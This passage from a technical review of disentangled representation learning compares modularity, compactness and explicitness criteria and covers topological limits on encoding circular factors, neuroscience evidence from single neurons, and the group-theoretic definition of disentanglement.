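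To score explicitness, Ridgeway and Mozer assume that each factor has a finite set of possible values. For each value, they train a logistic regression, a linear classifier, to predict from the whole code whether the factor has that value. They then compute the area under the classifier's ROC curve, which is the probability that the classifier ranks a random image with the value above a random image without it. An area of 0.5 is chance performance and 1 is perfect. The explicitness score is the average of these areas over all values of all factors.

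When a single coordinate has the values 1, 2 and 3 for arrow, heart and crescent, as in the earlier example, the classifiers for arrows and crescents score 1. The classifier for hearts can rank them above arrows or above crescents, but not both, so it scores 0.5, and the average is 0.83. If the code instead has one coordinate for each shape, every classifier scores 1, but shape takes up three dimensions. Even a factor with three values can therefore force a choice between compactness and linear explicitness. Ridgeway and Mozer discuss a similar factor with four values, arranged either along a line or across a plane, and point out that another common type of classifier could identify the values perfectly in both arrangements. They prefer a linear classifier because neural networks usually begin to process a code by taking weighted sums of its numbers.

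### Four codes that separate the criteria

Scores can fail for technical reasons, so definitions that do not depend on estimation are useful. Zhang and Sugiyama assume that the code has one part for each factor, that a part may contain several numbers, and that one knows beforehand which part belongs to which factor. An encoder is modular if each part depends only on its own factor. To check this, one holds that factor fixed, varies all the others, and sees whether the part changes. An encoder is explicit if some function, linear or not, recovers every factor from the code. They call this function a decoder, but it returns the factors, whereas an autoencoder's decoder returns an image. The decoder is modular if it recovers each factor from that factor's own part.

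Four of their examples show how far these properties can come apart. Here they are for two factors, position p₁ and hue h.

| Code | Part for position | Part for hue | Modular encoder | Explicit | Modular decoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0 | 0 | yes | no | none exists |
| Rotated | p₁ + h | p₁ − h | no | yes | no |
| Duplicated | (p₁, h) | (p₁, h) | no | yes | yes |
| Redundant | (p₁, p₁) | h | yes | yes | yes |

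The constant code is perfectly modular, because no part of it ever changes, but it is useless, so modularity can't be the whole definition of disentanglement. Explicitness can't be either, because the rotated code, which is the mixing code from earlier, preserves both factors but mixes them in each part.

The duplicated code is a less obvious failure. Its decoder cleanly reads position from the first part and hue from the second, ignoring the extra copy of the other factor in each part. But anyone who used the first part as a description of position, perhaps to train a system that must disregard colour, would pass on the hue as well. The code would still satisfy a definition based only on how the factors are read from it.

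The redundant code meets both main requirements and fails only on compactness. The two copies of position always agree in codes that come from real images, so a code like ((0.5, 0.9), 0.2) does not correspond to any figure. This is a drawback for someone who edits a code by hand and then generates an image from it, but Zhang and Sugiyama consider it minor.

None of the four codes is compact without being modular. The digit-alternating code from the start of this section is, once a second, dead dimension is added, because both factors sit in the first dimension. Ridgeway and Mozer include a code of this type among sixteen small examples. A code can be modular without being compact only if it has spare dimensions. Carbonneau and colleagues explain that if a code represents every factor and has exactly as many dimensions as factors, perfect modularity guarantees perfect compactness, because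 each dimension is already taken up by a different factor.

The same definitions lead to a way of measuring how far a code is from modular, as Zhang and Sugiyama showed in *Enriching Disentanglement* (2023). One of their examples has two binary factors and a code of two numbers:

(0, 0) → (1, 2),  (0, 1) → (3, 4),  (1, 0) → (5, 6),  (1, 1) → (7, 8)

If the code were modular, the first number would depend only on the first factor. Instead, it is 1 or 3 when the first factor is 0, and 5 or 7 when the factor is 1, a variance of 1 in either case. The second number is 2 or 6 when the second factor is 0, and 4 or 8 when the factor is 1, a variance of 4 in either case, so it is farther from modular than the first. Replacing each pair of values with its average gives the closest modular code, in which the first number is 2 or 6 and the second is 4 or 6. The method needs no regressor, and a result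 of zero guarantees modularity, but the result depends on the scale of the code. Multiplying every number by ten multiplies the variances by a hundred without changing which factors affect which numbers.

Zhang and Sugiyama also applied older scores to codes like the four above. The duplicated code got 1.00 on Eastwood and Williams's disentanglement score and on the scores introduced with the β-VAE and FactorVAE. This is probably because these scores treat the code as a list of single numbers. Each number in the duplicated code copies exactly one factor, and the fault appears only when the numbers are grouped into parts. The completeness score was 0.59, which did indicate a problem. The constant code got 0 on Eastwood and Williams's disentanglement score, although a dimension that tracks no factor fits the wording "at most one".

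### Why modular and explicit codes have modular decoders

Every modular and explicit code in the table also has a modular decoder, and Zhang and Sugiyama proved that this holds for all such codes. Suppose an encoder is modular and gives the same hue part for two different hues, say 0.2 and 0.4. Take two images that differ only in having these hues. Their hue parts are the same by assumption. Their other parts are also the same, because in a modular code those parts depend only on factors the two images share. The two images then have identical codes, so nothing could recover their hues from the codes, and the encoder is not explicit. In a modular and explicit code, therefore, different hues always give different hue parts, and one can read hue from the hue part alone. The same is true of every other factor.

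A similar argument works if explicitness means that a linear map recovers the factors. Suppose that hue equals a weighted sum of all the numbers in the code. Moving the figure does not change its hue, so the terms from the position part must add up to a constant. Hue therefore equals a weighted sum of the numbers in the hue part, plus that constant.

This result means that if a task requires only hue, one can throw away the rest of the code without losing anything relevant. The result assumes that every combination of factor values is possible, because the proof needs two images that differ only in hue. If hue and shape always changed together, an encoder could leave the shape part empty and still be explicit, because the hue part would reveal the shape.

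The converse is false, as the duplicated code shows. Zhang and Sugiyama considered repairing a decoder-based definition by adding the requirement that no function can recover one factor from another factor's part. They rejected this because the requirement is hard to verify and too weak. If the position part held p₁ and whether the hue is above or below 0.5, it would meet the requirement, since nobody could recover the exact hue from it, but it would still depend on hue. They concluded that modularity and explicitness of the encoder should define disentanglement. Ridgeway and Mozer had reached the same conclusion from practical considerations.

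### The dispute over compactness

Ridgeway and Mozer's main argument against compactness concerns angles. The most compact code for a figure's orientation is the angle θ. But images of a figure at 359 degrees and at 1 degree are almost identical, while their codes are 358 apart. If the code is instead the pair (sin θ, cos θ), the codes for these two orientations are only 0.035 apart, and nearby orientations have nearby codes all the way round the circle. The pair is modular, because both numbers depend only on orientation, and θ can be recovered from it. It fails only on compactness, because neither number alone determines θ. For example, a sine of 0.5 fits both 30 and 150 degrees. A topological argument leads to the same conclusion for any circular factor.

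They also worried that training could get stuck on a bad solution if the network had to find the smallest possible code, because few solutions would be acceptable. A network that may encode the same information more than once has many equally good solutions.

The angle example is convincing about continuity but less clear-cut under the explicitness criterion. If θ is a continuous number, uniform over the circle, a linear regression on sin θ and cos θ explains only 61 per cent of its variance, whereas θ predicts itself perfectly. The result reverses if orientation instead has ten evenly spaced values. In the (sin θ, cos θ) plane, a straight line can separate any one value from the other nine, but along the single coordinate θ, no threshold can separate a middle value from those on both sides. Whether (sin θ, cos θ) is more explicit than θ therefore depends on whether the factor is recorded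 as a continuous number or as a set of discrete values.

Carbonneau and colleagues extend the case against compactness to factors that are not simple quantities. A speaker's identity, for instance, includes pitch, speech rate and other qualities that even experts cannot list completely. A light source has a position, direction, colour, shape, size and intensity. Demanding a single dimension for either makes little sense, and measuring compactness properly would require first splitting the factor into one-dimensional parts. Modularity can be measured without this step, because one can check that a group of dimensions responds only to the speaker without knowing what each dimension represents.

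Their experiments also suggest that compactness scores do not distinguish useful extra dimensions from useless ones. They compared a code that stores each angle as a sine and cosine, which avoids a jump in the code, with one that stores each angle twice, which has no benefit. Eastwood and Williams's completeness score, calculated with random forests (averages of many decision trees), was 0.7 for both. The mutual information gap, which is the difference between the information about a factor in its best dimension and in its second-best, was 0 for both, even when the second code stored each angle four times.

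The main reason to keep compactness as a criterion is that it makes a representation easier to read. If each factor has its own number, a person can learn a figure's hue by looking at one number and alter the hue by changing it. Ridgeway and Mozer accept that compactness makes a code easier to interpret. Eastwood and Williams include it in their ideal, but concede that models with ordinary Gaussian latent variables cannot be expected to achieve it for circular factors. In their experiments with images of a teapot, several of the learned variables resembled the sine or cosine of the viewing angle.

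Hsu and colleagues still report compactness, but rank it "a distant third" after modularity and explicitness, partly because a code with more active dimensions than factors cannot be both perfectly modular and perfectly compact. If each active dimension encodes a single factor, at least two must encode the same one. *Disentanglement with Factor Quantized Variational Autoencoders* (2024) repeats this point and also gives priority to modularity. Such codes are common because designers seldom know the number of factors in advance and allow some extra dimensions. Hsu and colleagues gave every model twice as many dimensions as factors.

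Their own model, a quantized-latent autoencoder, restricts each number in the code to ten learned values. Some factors in their data have as many as 40 values, so one dimension cannot represent all the values of such a factor. On Shapes3D, this model reached a modularity of 0.95 and a compactness of 0.55. The β-TCVAE had a slightly higher compactness, 0.62, but a modularity of only 0.61, so choosing between the two by compactness would favor the model whose dimensions mix more factors.

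Part of the disagreement comes from an ambiguity that Zhang and Sugiyama identified. A code can fail to be compact because one factor can be recovered from a part that belongs to another, as in the duplicated code, or because a factor's own part contains several numbers, as with the sine and cosine. They argue that the first is a real fault and the second is mostly harmless. Modularity already rules out the first, so compactness adds only a preference for short parts. That preference is reasonable when people will read the code by eye, but it does not seem to belong in the definition of disentanglement.

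### Information that is present and information that is easy to read

The third criterion, explicitness, also combines two claims, that the code contains all the information about the factors and that a simple, usually linear, function can extract it. Eastwood and Williams recognised that their informativeness score depends on the regressor, because a linear regressor recovers only linearly available information, while a more flexible one can also recover information encoded nonlinearly.

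In their teapot experiment, the ranking of models depended on the regressor used to recover the factors. They trained several models on images with five factors (two viewing angles and the amounts of red, green and blue) and tried to predict the factors from ten code variables. With linear regressors, the average prediction error was 0.37 for an ordinary VAE and 0.23 for InfoGAN, an image generator trained so that its latent variables can be recovered from the pictures it produces. With random forests, the errors fell to 0.09 for the VAE and 0.13 for InfoGAN. InfoGAN made more of its information linearly available, but the VAE's code predicted the factors slightly better when the regressor could use nonlinear relationships.

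Eastwood, Nicolicioiu and colleagues (2022), in *DCI-ES*, split the criterion in two. They train a series of predictors of increasing capacity, meaning that each can represent more complicated functions than the last, and plot the prediction error against capacity. Informativeness depends on the lowest error that any of the predictors reaches. Explicitness, in their narrower sense, measures how soon the error gets there:

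E = 1 − A / A₀

A is the area between the curve and the horizontal line at its lowest point. A₀ is what the area would be if the error fell in a straight line from the level of guessing to the best possible level over the whole range of capacities. If the simplest predictor does as well as any other, A is 0 and E is 1.

Three simple codes illustrate the difference. A copy of the factors with some noise added has, in theory, an informativeness of 0.9 and an explicitness of 1, because the noise destroys some information but what is left is easy to read. An evenly mixed linear combination of the factors scores 1 on both and 0 on modularity. The raw pixels of an image contain nearly all the information about the factors. On photographs of a robot arm, their measured informativeness was 0.96 to 0.99, but their explicitness ranged from 0.44 to 0.82 depending on the type of predictor. By the same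 formula, a constant code has an explicitness of 1, because the simplest predictor does no worse than the others when the code contains no information. Explicitness in this sense is therefore meaningful only alongside informativeness.

"Explicitness" has several meanings in the literature. Zhang and Sugiyama call a code explicit if some function, however complicated, recovers the factors from it. *Towards an Improved Metric for Evaluating Disentangled Representations* (2024) scores explicitness as the information the code holds about a factor divided by the factor's entropy, which also leaves out how easily the factor can be read from the code. Hsu and colleagues require a linear predictor, and for continuous factors they score explicitness as the proportion of variance that a linear regression explains. Eastwood and colleagues use the term only for ease of reading. An image's pixels are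 highly explicit under the first two definitions and much less so under the two stricter ones, which are therefore closer to Bengio's wish for a simple transformation that predicts the factors.

Separating modularity from explicitness also revealed a problem with the β-VAE, the leading unsupervised method at the time. Ridgeway and Mozer trained it on images of video-game characters that differed in seven factors, including hair, armour and weapon. As they raised β above 1, modularity improved but explicitness got worse, a trade-off they called troubling and previously unreported. Raising β also removes information about the image, which is a likely cause of the drop in explicitness, but their explicitness score could not distinguish lost information from information that had become harder to extract.

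Later comparisons suggest that the trade-off is not general. On the robot-arm photographs, Eastwood and colleagues measured a modularity of 0.15 for the VAE and 0.46 for the β-VAE, using neural networks as predictors. Informativeness fell only from 0.99 to 0.96, and ease of reading hardly changed (0.71 and 0.74). In Hsu and colleagues' averages over four datasets, a plain autoencoder had a modularity of 0.40 and a linear explicitness of 0.81, compared with 0.59 and 0.81 for the β-VAE and 0.76 and 0.84 for the quantized-latent autoencoder. The loss that Ridgeway and Mozer found therefore seems to come from the particular penalty and data rather than from a conflict between the two criteria, both of which a plain copy of the factors satisfies.

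## Whether a factor needs its own coordinate

Modularity and compactness both describe the parts of a code, and so far a part has meant a coordinate or a group of coordinates chosen in advance. By that convention, the mixing code (p₁ + h, p₁ − h) is entangled. But moving the figure shifts the code along one diagonal of the plane, and repainting the figure shifts it along the other. The diagonals are perpendicular, so the code would separate the two factors perfectly if any direction could count as a part. Researchers disagree about whether parts should be defined by coordinates.

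The strictest view gives each factor its own coordinate, which makes the code axis-aligned. A looser view gives each factor a subspace, such as a line or plane in the space of codes, which can be tilted relative to the coordinates. The code's projection onto that subspace must depend on that factor alone. The loosest view doesn't reserve a coordinate or subspace for each factor. A factor can be a pattern spread over the whole code, as long as a known operation changes or reads out that factor and no other.

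| Code | Own coordinate | Own subspace | Own operation | Continuous in θ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (θ, h) | yes | yes | yes | no |
| (cos θ, sin θ, h) | hue only | yes | yes | yes |
| ((cos θ + h)/√2, sin θ, (cos θ − h)/√2) | no | yes | yes | yes |
| (eʰ cos θ, eʰ sin θ) | no | no | yes | yes |

The code in the third row is the one above it, tilted by 45 degrees. Its first and last numbers each depend on both factors, but their difference divided by √2 is h. The last row is a polar code, in which orientation sets the direction of a point from the origin and hue sets its distance. Turning the figure rotates the point, and raising the hue by 0.1 multiplies both numbers by 1.105. Each factor therefore has its own operation, although every weighted sum of the two numbers depends on both factors. But the polar code can represent a circular factor and an ordinary one in two numbers without a jump,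 whereas a code with a separate subspace for each factor needs three, and if each factor has only a single coordinate, a jump is unavoidable.

### Why a circle does not fit on a line

A single number cannot encode orientation continuously and still give every orientation a different code. Suppose a code c(θ) changes continuously all the way round the circle, and let d(θ) = c(θ) − c(θ + 180°). Half a turn swaps the two terms, which reverses the sign of d. A continuous quantity that changes sign must pass through zero, so at least one pair of opposite orientations has the same code. With c = cos θ, for example, 90 and 270 degrees both get 0. A code can avoid such an overlap only by jumping somewhere, as the angle θ does when it drops from 360 to 0, and better training cannot change this. Hue would have the same problem if it ran round a colour wheel instead of from 0 to 1.

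A plane solves the problem for a single figure, but not for every image. *Addressing the Topological Defects of Disentanglement via Distributed Operators* (Bouchacourt, Ibrahim and Deny, 2021) begins with images made of three pixels in a ring, whose contents can shift by one or two places. An image with one bright pixel has three distinct positions, so the position part of the code needs three distinct points. These points must be the same for every image, or the position part would also reveal which image it was. But an all-black image looks the same in every position, so it has only one code, which cannot contain three different position values. Bouchacourt and colleagues proved more generally that if a finite group of transformations acts on the space of all images of a given size, no continuous encoder can keep the transformation in one subspace and everything else in another.

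Almost symmetric images also cause problems. If an equilateral triangle has a tiny nick in one corner, turning it by 120 degrees barely changes the picture, but a code for orientation has to put the two pictures a third of a circle apart. The running example avoids this only because its arrows, hearts and crescents are all clearly asymmetric. If the crescent could gradually fatten into a disc, its images at different orientations would become identical while their codes stayed apart, so the encoder would be discontinuous. A polar code could keep the encoder continuous by shrinking the point's distance from the origin to zero as the crescent became round, but the numbers for orientation would then also carry information about shape.

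The theorem does not show how closely a continuous encoder could approximate separate subspaces, so Bouchacourt and colleagues also ran experiments. A β-VAE trained on handwritten 4s at ten angles learned a coordinate that rotated the digit. When it was trained on all ten digits, rotation affected many coordinates and was not confined to any low-dimensional subspace. Unsupervised models can fail for other reasons, so a supervised test is more informative. An autoencoder that was given the angle between two images, and had to represent the rotation in a fixed plane, replaced many of 2,000 simple shapes with a stereotyped shape. This result is consistent with the theorem, although Bouchacourt and colleagues accept that a larger model with more training might do better.

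### Spreading each factor over the whole code

They solve this by changing the definition. A representation counts as disentangled if the model has a separate operator for each type of transformation, and if transforming an image and then encoding it gives the same result as encoding it and then applying the operator. Each operator may act on the whole code. In the three-pixel example, the operator for sliding moves every number in the code along by one place. It turns (1, 0, 0) into (0, 1, 0) and leaves (0, 0, 0) unchanged, so the black image is no longer a problem. The definition also covers transformations whose order matters, such as turning a figure about the centre of the image and sliding it.

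With such shift operators, even a linear autoencoder learned rotations, translations and combinations of the two. The same autoencoder failed when its operator could act on only two dimensions. The shift operators handle only transformations that return to the start after a finite number of steps, and training requires pairs of images from before and after a transformation. It is also unclear how to extend the method to an object that turns in depth, because parts of it disappear from view.

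A more basic objection is that the definition seems too easy to satisfy. In the three-pixel example, the code is the image itself. In general, an encoder that copies its input meets the definition whenever the transformations act on images, because the same transformations can serve as the operators on the code. Bouchacourt and colleagues note that one could learn operators directly on images, and say that an encoder is still useful for rearranging information or removing what is irrelevant. But then disentangling is mostly a matter of finding the operators, and the definition places few constraints on the code.

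Velasquez Olivera, Thomas and Saad (2026), in *Disentanglement with Holographic Reduced Representations*, spread factors over the code in a different way. Their model has a fixed random vector sᵢ for each slot, which ideally comes to stand for one factor, and a learned list of vectors vᵢ for the values. The code is a sum:

z = s₁ ⊗ v₁ + s₂ ⊗ v₂ + … + sₘ ⊗ vₘ

The symbol ⊗ is circular convolution, which combines two vectors of length d into a third vector of the same length that resembles neither. For a red figure at 90 degrees, one term binds "hue" to "red" and another binds "orientation" to "90 degrees". Changing the figure's color replaces the first term, which changes nearly every number in z. To read the orientation, the model convolves z with an approximate inverse of the "orientation" vector. This gives the vector for "90 degrees" plus noise, and the model then picks the value on its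 list whose vector is closest.

Part of the noise is cross-talk from the other terms, which all share the same d numbers. With m slots, the signal-to-noise ratio is about 1/m, so every extra slot makes all the others harder to read. Velasquez Olivera and colleagues derive an upper limit of (md/2) log(1 + 1/m) on the information in the code. This is 0.58 bits for each of the d numbers with two slots, and it never exceeds 0.72 for any number of slots. Adding slots therefore mostly divides the same capacity into smaller shares. A similar trade-off arises in superposition, where a network stores more features than it has dimensions.

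The model's average modularity score over four image datasets was 0.68, slightly higher than the 0.65 of Hsu and colleagues' quantized-latent autoencoder. The model's units are vectors, so the score makes sense for the slots retrieved from z, not for the individual numbers in z, each of which depends on every factor. Whether the code is disentangled therefore depends on whether retrieving the slots counts as part of the representation or as a later step.

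### Orthogonal and abstract codes

Some neuroscientists define disentanglement by angles between directions. Vafidis, Bhargava and Rangel (2024), in *Disentangling Representations through Multi-task Learning*, call a representation disentangled if it encodes the factors orthogonally, and abstract if it encodes them both linearly and approximately orthogonally. Neither definition requires axis alignment. The tilted code in the table is disentangled in this sense, but not abstract with respect to the angle θ, because no linear function recovers θ from its sine and cosine. The mixing code is both. The code (p₁ + h, h) is neither, although a linear map recovers both factors from it, because moving and repainting the figure shift this code in directions only 45 degrees apart. (The paper is not entirely consistent: in its experiments, "abstract" refers to linear decoding that generalises, and orthogonality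 is an additional test for disentanglement.)

Vafidis and colleagues argue that "there is nothing special about individual factors being encoded by individual neurons." They trained networks to judge which side of each of several lines a hidden point was on, from a series of noisy, scrambled observations. The factors were the point's two coordinates. They trained a linear decoder to recover these factors from the activity of a recurrent network, leaving out one quarter of the possible points. On that quarter, the decoder explained 96 per cent of the variance, compared with 97 per cent for a decoder trained on all four quarters. The directions for the two factors also came closer to a right angle as the number of tasks grew. Yet individual units responded to both factors, so a score based on single units would have rated the network as entangled.

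The experiment shows that linear decoding can generalise well without axis alignment. But orthogonality has its own weakness, because it depends on the units chosen for each coordinate. Doubling the first number in the mixing code reduces the angle between the directions for position and hue from 90 degrees to 53, without changing which factors affect which numbers. Axis alignment survives any such rescaling, but rotating the code destroys it while preserving orthogonality.

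### Evidence from single neurons

If coordinates were arbitrary, we would have no reason to expect individual neurons to match individual factors. Higgins, Chang and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Unsupervised deep learning identifies semantic disentanglement in single inferotemporal face patch neurons*, using recordings of 159 neurons in a face-selective area of the macaque brain. Two monkeys had viewed 2,100 photographs of faces, and the researchers trained β-VAEs on mirror images of the same photographs. They then predicted each neuron's firing from a model's latent variables and measured how far the prediction relied on a single variable, using an entropy score like that of Eastwood and Williams. The β-VAEs scored higher than all the other models, including ordinary VAEs and a handcrafted model of faces. Their scores also matched the ceiling obtained by comparing small samples of the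 neurons with the whole population.

In the most relevant test, Higgins and colleagues replaced the real neurons with random combinations of them, and the match became much worse. This is good evidence that the neurons are not an arbitrary mixture, but weaker evidence that each one encodes a single factor, because every artificial neuron was a positively weighted average of all 159 real ones, a much heavier mixture than a rotation. They also reconstructed faces that the model had never seen from just 12 neurons, each matched to one latent variable. However, the β-VAE captured only some of the ways faces differ. A single latent variable explained more than half as much variance as all 50 variables of the handcrafted model for only about 10 per cent of the neurons.

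In *Disentanglement with Biological Constraints* (2022), Whittington, Dorrell and colleagues offer an explanation for such neurons. Firing rates cannot be negative, and firing uses energy, which they measure as the average squared firing rate, summed over neurons. Suppose position (p₁) and hue (h) vary independently and uniformly from −1 to 1. If one neuron encodes each factor, each needs a baseline rate of 1 to avoid negative rates, and the total energy is 2.67. If the neurons instead encode the rotated combinations 0.8p₁ − 0.6h and 0.6p₁ + 0.8h, each combination can fall to −1.4, so each baseline must be 1.4 and the total energy is 4.59. For linear codes, Whittington and colleagues proved that under suitable constraints, the code that uses the least energy has at most one factor per neuron. Several neurons may share a factor, so the paper's definition corresponds to modularity without compactness.

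One of their theorems was published without the restriction to linear codes, and a later correction gives a counterexample with four neurons. Two neurons encode the positive and negative parts of (p₁ + h)/√2, and the other two encode those of (p₁ − h)/√2. Every neuron depends on both factors, yet none needs a baseline, and the code uses half the energy of the best linear code with the same total read-out weight. An axis-aligned code that splits p₁ and h into positive and negative parts uses the same energy, so saving energy gives no reason to prefer either code in this case. For nonlinear networks, the evidence that these constraints favour single-factor neurons comes from simulations.

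The factors don't have to be independent either. In *Range, not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations*, Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues (2024) found that it matters most whether the factors can reach their extremes together. The neuron for 0.8p₁ − 0.6h needs its high baseline only because the lowest position can occur with the highest hue. If that combination never occurs, the baseline can be lower. If the factors are also uncorrelated, a mixed neuron with a baseline below 1 uses less energy than two separate neurons with baselines of 0.8 and 0.6. In one of their experiments, removing a single data point switched the best code from single-factor to mixed neurons.

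*How much neuroscience does a neuroscientist need to know?* (Whittington and Dorrell, 2026) concludes that single neurons deserve study alongside the geometry of whole populations. For example, grid cells and place cells both respond to an animal's location. They look very similar in a low-dimensional summary of population activity, but clearly different when examined individually. Whittington and Dorrell concede that other population analyses can also tell them apart, and describe their broader thesis as "a long way from substantiated". The mixed units of Vafidis and colleagues were also non-negative, but they do not contradict the energy argument. In the linear networks that Whittington and colleagues trained, removing either non-negativity or the energy penalties was enough to produce mixed neurons.

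### Reading single units or using a linear probe

With an axis-aligned code, a person can vary one number and work out from the decoded images what it represents, even if nobody had thought of that factor before. Higgins and colleagues asked 300 people to do this for 11 latent variables, picking from a list of labels. On average, 32 per cent chose the most popular label, compared with 12 per cent expected by chance. Working out what a number represents is harder with a tilted code, because changing one number alters several properties at once and there are infinitely many other directions to try.

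The alternative is a linear probe, a predictor like those used for the linear explicitness scores. It recovers the factors equally well from the copying code and the mixing code, so axis alignment may make little difference to a later stage of a brain or network that also reads the code linearly. But a probe can find only factors with labelled examples, and its success is not evidence that single units are meaningful. It can also miss a factor that is fully present. In the polar code, if all orientations are equally common at every hue, a linear probe explains none of the variance in hue, even though the point's distance from the origin determines hue exactly.

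## The definition by symmetry transformations

Modularity, compactness and explicitness all compare a code with a predefined list of factors. In *Towards a Definition of Disentangled Representations*, Higgins, Amos and colleagues at DeepMind (2018) called the usual notion of generative factors ill-defined and replaced it with transformations that change one aspect of the world and leave the rest unchanged. For example, sliding a figure sideways changes its position but not its hue, while repainting it changes its hue but not its position. On this view, position and hue are separate factors because sliding and repainting are separate transformations, and a code is disentangled if each transformation changes only its own part of the code.

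The idea comes from physics, where the study of symmetries has led to predictions. In 1962, for example, Murray Gell-Mann predicted a new particle from a gap in a classification based on symmetry, and experimenters found it two years later.

### Groups and actions in a grid world

The paper's main example is an object on a grid. It can step left, right, up or down, and its colour can step forwards or backwards round a colour wheel. The grid wraps around, so an object that steps off the right edge reappears on the left. Suppose there are N columns, N rows and N colours, each numbered from 0 to N − 1. A state of this world is then w = (p₁, p₂, h), and there are N³ states. (Hue ran from 0 to 1 in the running example, but here it runs in a circle.)

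Let R be one step right, U one step up and C one step along the colour wheel. Together with everything one can do by combining them, they form a group. A group is a set of transformations in which

- performing two members in a row always amounts to a single member,
- the way one brackets a longer sequence makes no difference,
- one member does nothing, and
- every member has an inverse that undoes it.

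A step left undoes R. When N = 4, three more steps right also undo it, because four steps right lead back to the start. A group is cyclic if it consists of the repetitions of a single step, as the N horizontal moves do.

A group action is a rule for what each member of a group does to each element of some set. For example, R · (p₁, p₂, h) = (p₁ + 1, p₂, h), where column N counts as column 0. The identity transformation must leave every element unchanged, and a combined transformation must have the same effect as its steps performed one after another. One group can act on several sets, and the definition needs the same group to act on both the states of the world and the codes.

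Each member of the grid world's group is a triple, such as "two steps right, one step up, no change of colour", and two triples combine entry by entry. Such a group is a direct product, written G = Gₓ × G_y × G_c for the horizontal moves, the vertical moves and the colour changes. With N = 4 it has 64 members. In a direct product, transformations from different subgroups commute, so stepping right and then repainting gives the same result as repainting and then stepping right.

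### The three conditions

Let m be the composite map from states of the world to codes, which Higgins and colleagues write as f. The code is disentangled with respect to a split of the group into G₁ × … × Gₙ if it meets three conditions:

1. **Action.** The group acts on the code space Z, so that T · z is defined for every transformation T and every code z that can occur.
2. **Equivariance.** m(T · w) = T · m(w) for every transformation T and every state w.
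3. **Split.** Z consists of subspaces, Z = Z₁ ⊕ … ⊕ Zₙ, and each subgroup changes only its own. With two subgroups, (T₁, T₂) · (z₁, z₂) = (T₁ · z₁, T₂ · z₂).

An encoder is equivariant if moving the object and then encoding the new image gives the same code as encoding the original image and then applying the move to the code.

If no two states share a code, there is always an action on the codes that makes the encoder equivariant: T · z is the code of the state obtained by applying T to the state whose code is z. If some states do share a code, such an action exists only if they still share a code after every transformation. Take N = 4 and a hue part that records only whether the hue is 0. Hues 1 and 3 both get the value "no". One step along the colour wheel turns them into hues 2 and 0, whose values are "no" and "yes", so the step has no single effect on "no". A part that records whether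 the hue is odd or even is acceptable, since each step switches the value. Both parts depend on hue alone and would pass Zhang and Sugiyama's test of modularity. The symmetry definition is stricter because it also restricts which information a part may discard.

For one-to-one codes, the split is the only requirement that can rule a code out, and it can do so only because the parts must be subspaces. If any way of sorting the codes were enough, every one-to-one code would pass, since one could sort the codes by the position and hue they came from. The polar code, in which orientation sets a point's direction from the origin and hue sets its distance, fails because its parts are not subspaces. The subspaces don't have to follow the coordinate axes, so tilting a disentangled code leaves it disentangled. The distributed operators of Bouchacourt and colleagues keep the action and equivariance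 but drop the split.

Higgins and colleagues also define a linear disentangled representation, in which every transformation acts on the code as a matrix. The matrix for a combined transformation must be the product of the matrices for its steps. Mathematicians call such an assignment of matrices a group representation, a different sense of the word "representation" from the one in machine learning. Because of the split, each matrix consists of separate blocks along the diagonal, one for each subgroup.

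### A code that meets the linear version

For the grid world, Higgins and colleagues give this code:

m(p₁, p₂, h) = (e^{2πip₁/N}, e^{2πip₂/N}, e^{2πih/N})

Each entry is a complex number, which corresponds to a point in a plane. The number e^{iφ} lies at angle φ on the circle of radius 1 around the origin, and multiplying any point by e^{iα} rotates it by α about the origin. The code therefore consists of three points on this circle, one each for the column, the row and the hue. Written as real numbers, it has six entries, two for each point.

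The transformations turn the dials:

R · (z₁, z₂, z₃) = (e^{2πi/N} z₁, z₂, z₃)
U · (z₁, z₂, z₃) = (z₁, e^{2πi/N} z₂, z₃)
C · (z₁, z₂, z₃) = (z₁, z₂, e^{2πi/N} z₃)

To check equivariance for R, we start with a state (p₁, p₂, h). Moving first and then encoding gives e^{2πi(p₁+1)/N} on the first dial. Encoding first and then applying R gives e^{2πi/N} · e^{2πip₁/N}, which is the same number. The other two dials don't change either way. The rule also holds in the last column, where p₁ = N − 1, because the product is e^{2πi} = 1, which is the code for column 0. The same calculation works for U and C, and every other transformation is a sequence of these three.

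With N = 4, the four points on each dial are 1, i, −1 and −i. An object in column 3 and row 1 with hue 2 has the code (−i, i, −1). A step right takes the object to column 0, where its code is (1, i, −1). A quarter turn of the first dial gives the same result, since it multiplies the first entry by i and −i × i = 1.

Each of R, U and C turns one dial and leaves the other two unchanged, so the split is easy to see. The action is also linear. A quarter turn, for example, is the matrix that sends (a, b) to (−b, a), and the whole action uses 6 × 6 matrices with three 2 × 2 blocks.

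A code can be linear and equivariant without being disentangled. Leave out the rows and consider

(e^{2πi(p₁+h)/N}, e^{2πih/N})

This code identifies every column and hue, and each transformation only turns its dials. But it fails the definition because repainting the object turns both dials, and no part of the code tracks position without also responding to hue. With the mixing code (p₁ + h, p₁ − h), one could use the diagonals as the parts, but here no tilted subspace separates position from hue. The code would satisfy the definition if "repaint and step left" replaced repainting as a basic operation, so whether a code counts as disentangled depends on how one splits the group.

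Each dial needs two real numbers. Caselles-Dupré, Garcia-Ortiz and Filliat (2019), in *Symmetry-Based Disentangled Representation Learning requires Interaction with Environments*, studied the grid without colour and argued that a linear disentangled code for it needs four dimensions, although two numbers are enough to describe the state. A linear map of a single number multiplies it by some constant a. After N steps the number must be back where it started, so a multiplied by itself N times must equal 1, and the only real candidates are 1 and −1. A one-number part can therefore take two values at most. (Their theorem states that only constant codes remain in two dimensions. If N is even, a code that marks odd and even columns with −1 and 1 is another exception, but it does not identify the column either.)

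### What a trained model kept and lost

Higgins and colleagues compared their definition with the output of an existing method. They trained CCI-VAE, the version of the β-VAE in which Burgess and colleagues gradually raise the capacity of the code, on images of the grid world. The result was close to

m(p₁, p₂, h) ≈ (λ₁p₁, λ₂p₂, λ₃h)

where the λs are constants. The model had given column, row and hue a coordinate each, so the separation was good. But a step right now adds λ₁ to the first coordinate, and adding a constant is not a linear map, because a linear map leaves zero at zero. The wrap-around was also gone. The first and last columns are neighbours in this world, but their codes lie at opposite ends of a line.

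Higgins and colleagues call this code an acceptable approximation. An exact version would fully satisfy the general definition, because the code is one-to-one and "add λ₁, except in the last column, where you return to 0" is a valid action. The model itself does not include this rule, which Caselles-Dupré and colleagues supplied separately. They trained a similar model on the colourless grid, then a second network to predict how each move changes the code. The second network learned the jump at the edge, and the two networks together met the definition.

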